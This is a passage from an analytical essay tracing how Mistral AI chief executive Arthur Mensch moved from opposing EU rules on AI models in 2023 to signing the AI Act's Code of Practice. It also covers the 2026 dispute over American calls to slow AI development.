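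Mistral is much closer to that challenger than to the start-up. In 2026 it had 1,000 employees and was targeting €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, according to French Tech Journal. The Next Web put its last valuation at nearly €11.7 billion, against roughly $965 billion for Anthropic. Mensch's complaint makes sense for a company in this position, but the size of the disadvantage depends on how much the duties actually cost. Hacker, citing the study that put compliance at roughly 1% of development costs, wrote that Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha could and should pay it. That forecast was made before any company had complied with the Act. Still, Mensch himself has called the burden manageable, which fits a small cost better than a ruinous one.

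The lobbying record from 2023 also complicates Mensch's story that tiers favour incumbents, because at least one incumbent argued on his side. Google's paper recommended rejecting a proposed tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". Google could have opposed the tier because it would cost the company money, even if it would hurt smaller rivals more. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that Aleph Alpha had insisted on regulating only applications and that the German government took up the point. The group described the resistance to rules on foundation models as a Big Tech talking point.

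### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

By 2026 some of the leading companies were asking for restraint, and Mensch's charge became more direct. In June he accused his American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear) and of seeking to "solidify monopolies", according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop others from catching up. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the deal. Anthropic made the suggestion days after filing confidentially to go public.

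Mistral repeated the charge as a company on 15 September, the date of Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). Its statement accused "some incumbents" of using the moment to consolidate their position. This time it was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, set out Amodei's proposals:

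- companies should slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities;
- leading developers should get a waiver from antitrust law so that they can develop safety measures together;
- independent evaluators should work permanently inside the companies and monitor whether they comply.

Amodei wanted companies to do this voluntarily while governments worked on laws. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that development needed pacing.

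Others shared Mistral's suspicion. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, told Reuters that he could see the leaders' self-interest in making everyone behind them slow down. Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss privacy software company, called the American proposals "totally self-serving". Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs warned that "arbitrary thresholds" separating big laboratories from newcomers would discourage open innovation. According to Constantin, the US presidential adviser David Sacks told technology companies to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic.

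The proposals differ in how much they would help incumbents. Companies like Mistral would gain ground if only the leaders slowed down, but the leaders would keep their lead if everyone slowed down by the same amount, which was Lescure's worry. The antitrust waiver carries the clearest danger, because it would let the largest companies jointly set standards that others might later have to meet. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called it "regulatory capture" for a few companies to define what is dangerous, pick the inspectors and escape competition law.

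Mistral has as much at stake as the companies it accuses. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating its partnership with Microsoft while lobbying fiercely for looser rules. According to The Next Web, Mensch conceded in June 2026 that Mistral did not yet have the best language models. In September he told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation would narrow it considerably. A binding slowdown would interrupt that plan. Mistral also sells itself to European customers as an alternative to American suppliers, so it benefits when customers distrust those suppliers.

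These interests are a reason to check what each side says about its own costs and its rivals' motives. They are not evidence of whether 10^25 FLOP is a sensible threshold or whether an outside evaluator would catch a dangerous model. Motives are also hard to judge from outside. The day before Mensch's CNBC interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards. The cancellation presumably cost OpenAI sales, though it may also have protected the company's reputation. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, judged Amodei's ideas individually. He wanted AI development to accelerate, but he endorsed putting independent evaluators inside the companies.

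## From opposing model rules to working under them

In 2023 Mensch told EU lawmakers not to regulate AI models. Two years later Mistral signed a code of practice for complying with the EU's rules on those models. Mensch has never withdrawn the principle that law should govern how AI is used, but his and Mistral's requests to lawmakers have changed considerably.

### The 2023 negotiations

Until October 2023 the negotiators seemed close to a deal, according to JD Supra's *Monthly notes on digital technology and law*. Spain, which then chaired the council of member states, had proposed different levels of duties for different types of foundation model. The European Parliament wanted significant duties for all of them, including human rights guarantees and measures to reduce risk. In mid-November France, Germany and Italy submitted a paper asking to replace the heavy obligations for the most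 powerful models with a kind of mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct.

In the same days, Mensch said that nobody can regulate "an engine devoid of usage". He went further than the governments' paper, since he wanted no rules for models and the governments would have accepted a soft one.

The Future of Life Institute thought even the soft rule was worthless. It argued that codes of conduct have no legal force and that the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation. The institute also saw little value in the suggested model cards, short documents in which developers describe their models, because many developers already published them and the cards rely on developers' assessments of their own work.

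It is uncertain how much Mistral had to do with the governments' paper, but its link to the French government is well documented. Cédric O was France's state secretary for digital affairs until May 2022. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a hearing at which O testified under oath, he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. O said that Mistral had expressed scepticism about regulating the technology itself. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reported that French senators criticised their government's position in December 2023, partly over copyright and partly over the alleged influence of lobbyists, including O.

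None of this shows that Mistral prompted the paper. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the three governments were "presumably" protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and JD Supra wrote that they were "apparently" trying to support European models. Both inferred a motive from who stood to benefit. The inference is plausible, but a government that wanted a national AI industry could have reached the same position without lobbying. O told the inquiry that his views had not changed "one iota" since he was a minister. That may be true, but the senators were complaining about conflicts of interest, which a lobbyist can have even if his views are sincere.

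The December compromise kept binding rules for models and applied the strictest only to the most powerful ones. Mensch had lost his argument for regulating applications instead of models, but the compromise was lighter than Parliament's version, which would have imposed risk-reduction duties on every foundation model.

O's later account of this defeat is unreliable in places. He told the inquiry that the Commission rushed to regulate large models after a public letter from Elon Musk about AI risk, and that the provisions he objects to arrived in September 2023. But Parliament had already adopted its own duties for foundation models in June. He also said that a company must seek authorisation once a model's training passes a certain amount of computing power, but the Act only requires the company to notify the Commission.

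### "Very workable with"

O had warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral. When TIME reminded Mensch of this in May 2024, after Parliament had passed the law, he called the Act "very workable with". He said Mistral already met its constraints because the company documented and evaluated its models.

Mensch's tone had changed greatly within six months, but the principle stayed the same. In the same interview, he said it was important to control the quality of applications on the market rather than regulate the technology used to make them. He also said he saw no risk in open-sourcing models and could not foresee Mistral holding one back because of its capabilities.

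The law had also changed between the two remarks. In November 2023 Mensch was attacking a proposal that might have placed heavy duties on all of Mistral's models. By May 2024 those duties applied only to models with systemic risk, and Bruegel had recently put every model then available below the compute threshold. If Bruegel was right, Mensch called the Act workable when its most demanding part didn't yet apply to his company.

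His remaining request was that transparency about training data be weighed against trade secrets. Mensch said Mistral would "really love to enable" such transparency, but much of the company's intellectual property lay in how it selected and processed data, and as a small company it was defensive about the only thing it had. The Act already required a public summary of training content, so the dispute was now about how detailed that summary should be. Mensch said Mistral had been invited to contribute to the technical specifications and was confident of finding something acceptable to everyone.

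He also appeared before the French Senate's economic affairs committee that month, on 22 May according to the Sénat's *Mistral AI audition de M. Arthur Mensch*. In the excerpts in French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, he said that content-generating models involve a selection of biases and values, and that Mistral lets developers and users build in the values they choose. This fits his view that application makers should be responsible for their products. But a model already has some values before any application maker changes them, so it is less neutral than he told TIME it was.

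### The pause letter and the Code of Practice

Mensch's criticism had become even milder by March 2025, when he called the Act workable despite its focus on technology. Bertuzzi reported that Mensch thought the Act might have been premature, but named Europe's fragmented market and its companies' ambition to adopt AI as major challenges. His complaint about the Act's focus on technology was a short version of his 2023 objection, so he had kept the principle but no longer treated it as urgent.

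Four months later he signed a letter asking the Commission to pause the Act. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group, published it under the title "Stop the Clock". MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) listed Mistral among the companies behind the letter, and ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* named Mensch personally. SpaceDaily counted 46 executives among the signatories.

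Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) quotes the request in full. The signatories wanted a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for high-risk systems and the rules for general-purpose models. This would have moved the start of the model duties from August 2025 to August 2027, and the start of the first high-risk rules from August 2026 to August 2028. The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation and pointed out that the Code of Practice, due in May, had still not appeared. They also asked the Commission to use the delay to simplify both sets of rules.

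The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson said "there is no grace period, there is no pause", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Code came out on 10 July, a week after the letter. By 30 July Mistral had agreed to it, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The list also includes Aleph Alpha, which, like Mistral, had wanted the law to regulate only applications, but it does not include Meta.

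Signing the letter and then the Code is less contradictory than it looks, because a company can think a deadline is too early and still prepare to meet it. The complaint in the letter was that companies didn't know how to comply, and the Code explained how. The duties were going to apply from 2 August whether or not Mistral signed. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrated compliance in some other way would get.

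But the letter's signatories had asked for a two-year delay, and Mistral, one of them, committed to the Code within three weeks of seeing it. Either the model duties were easier to meet than the letter suggested, or Mistral decided that signing was safer than staying out. Mensch had told TIME that Mistral already met the Act's constraints, which supports the first explanation. The banks and manufacturers that signed the letter had a better case for a long delay, because they faced the high-risk rules, for which the technical standards were still unfinished.

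The letter is harder to reconcile with Mensch's principle than with the Code. If law should govern applications, the high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring tools and medical software, are the part of the Act most worth keeping on schedule. The signatories asked the Commission to delay these rules and the model rules equally, whereas Mensch's principle would have supported delaying only the model rules. He may have accepted a text that 46 companies could agree on, but at this point he was asking for a delay to the law instead of a different kind of law.

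Mistral also made a concession by signing, because the safety and security chapter sets out how a provider should manage systemic risks from its most advanced models, whatever anyone builds on them. The chapter applies only to companies with models in that category, so signing it initially requires little of a company without one. But it commits Mistral to a method of model-level risk management if one of its models qualifies. The Future of Life Institute's objection to codes of conduct is also weaker here than it was in 2023, because a company that leaves this Code still has the legal duties.

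### What Mistral asked for in 2026

Mistral AI set out its requests to the EU in a 2026 white paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*. Mensch's foreword is about Europe's dependence on foreign technology and doesn't discuss whether law should cover models or applications. The recommendations are the company's. On the AI Act, Mistral asks the EU to:

- clarify the documentation requirements and produce harmonised standards faster;
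- define the systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose models;
- let developers of those models use regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

These requests would improve the model rules rather than repeal them. The second, about the compute threshold, is the most surprising because Mensch has complained about such thresholds. The Act already sets one, so Mistral presumably wants a clearer or more current definition, but the recommendation doesn't say whether the threshold should go up or down. The sandbox request would bring regulators closer to model development in return for a safer place to experiment.

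The white paper also proposes that the EU publish standards and guidelines before new rules can apply, which extends the complaint in the pause letter to EU lawmaking in general. Other proposals include a single portal for compliance reports, one system for reporting incidents, and exemptions for companies that already meet an equivalent duty under another law. Mistral says these measures can reduce compliance work without sacrificing the regulation's aims.

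Mensch made a similar complaint under oath on 12 May 2026, the day before O's hearing. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he described many overlapping laws on data protection, copyright and AI that are not quite consistent and that national authorities enforce with varying strictness. Mistral had a compliance team of five, which he called "jouable" (doable) for a company of its size, though tiresome. He worried more about new entrepreneurs, who might be scared off and leave for the United States.

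Five people are 0.5% of Mistral's 1,000 employees, and they also deal with laws other than the AI Act. Engineers who test and document models add to the cost, but Mensch said in 2024 that Mistral did that work anyway. So, by his figures, the model duties seem to be a small expense for Mistral. The main regulatory burden he described was having to open a separate company in each European country, under that country's employment law and tax rules.

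At the hearing, Mensch relied on his argument that regulation favours large companies, which would count equally against strict rules for applications. He did not repeat his view that law should regulate uses instead of models.

Mensch also moved further from the idea that a model is a neutral tool. He told the inquiry that Mistral's models have "une certaine politique" (a certain politics), and that without European models Europe would depend on choices and biases from the United States and China. He concluded that Europe should build its own models, and did not suggest regulating them. But if a model's developers make choices that matter to a whole continent, it is harder to argue that there is nothing to regulate until someone builds a product.

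Mensch said that models that write code can choose more or less secure software components, and that Mistral works constantly to make the generated code safer because its customers ask for it. This supports his 2024 argument about pressure from application makers, in a case where insecure code would directly harm the customer.

### The omnibus and the start of enforcement

The EU then delayed its rules on uses of AI but not its rules on models. The Commission proposed the digital omnibus in November 2025, four months after rejecting the pause letter, and it received final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The letter's signatories therefore got a delay of 12 to 16 months for applications, out of the 24 they wanted, and none for models.

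This is the wrong order for someone who thinks the law should start with applications, yet neither Mensch nor Mistral appears to have objected publicly. Mensch did not mention the omnibus at his May hearing, when the delay was still under negotiation.

O did object to the delay to the high-risk rules, telling the same inquiry that he regretted it, especially where children are involved. His new company sells AI education products to parents, and he said the rules wouldn't help his business but it was normal for them to apply. He would even tighten some of them. O made clear that he wasn't speaking for Mistral, so his view can't be taken as Mensch's, but it shows what the principle implies when someone applies it to his own products.

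Mensch does not appear to have commented on the start of enforcement on 2 August either. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Mistral, that would be €30 million if it meets its 2026 revenue target. Later in August the Commission used its powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the companies, so it isn't known whether Mistral was among them (Euractiv, 2026, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September, Mensch and Mistral spoke about regulation again, criticising the American companies calling for a slowdown.

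Outsiders can check little of Mistral's compliance, because the Act doesn't require it to publish most of the documentation. The main exception is the summary of training content, the subject Mensch was most guarded about in 2024. For older models such as Mistral Large 2, that summary isn't due until August 2027. Mistral has published some things voluntarily. Its head of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told the May inquiry that Mistral was the first AI company to analyse the environmental impact of its models over their whole life cycle, working with the French ecological transition agency. That analysis is useful to customers, but it doesn't show what text the models were trained on.

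### Accommodation or retreat

This history can be read as Mensch keeping his principle while adapting to a law he couldn't stop. The TIME interview is good evidence for this, because he restated the principle and called the Act workable in the same conversation. The March 2025 remark also fits, since he could comply with the Act without agreeing with it. Once the Act had passed, asking for clearer thresholds was more likely to succeed than asking for repeal.

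The other reading is that he retreated. In 2023 he wanted no new rules for models, in 2025 he wanted a delay, and in 2026 his company wanted clearer model rules. During the same period he signed a letter asking for the rules on uses to be postponed and apparently said nothing when the EU postponed them.

The first reading explains Mensch's statements up to March 2025 well, but not what he and Mistral asked for afterward. A wish for less regulatory work, on both models and applications, better explains the pause letter, the white paper and the silence on the omnibus. It also fits Mistral's business, since the company now builds applications for large customers and would have to meet some of the postponed rules. Mensch may still believe that the law should govern uses, but the evidence since mid-2025 doesn't show him pressing for that when the EU was deciding which rules to delay.
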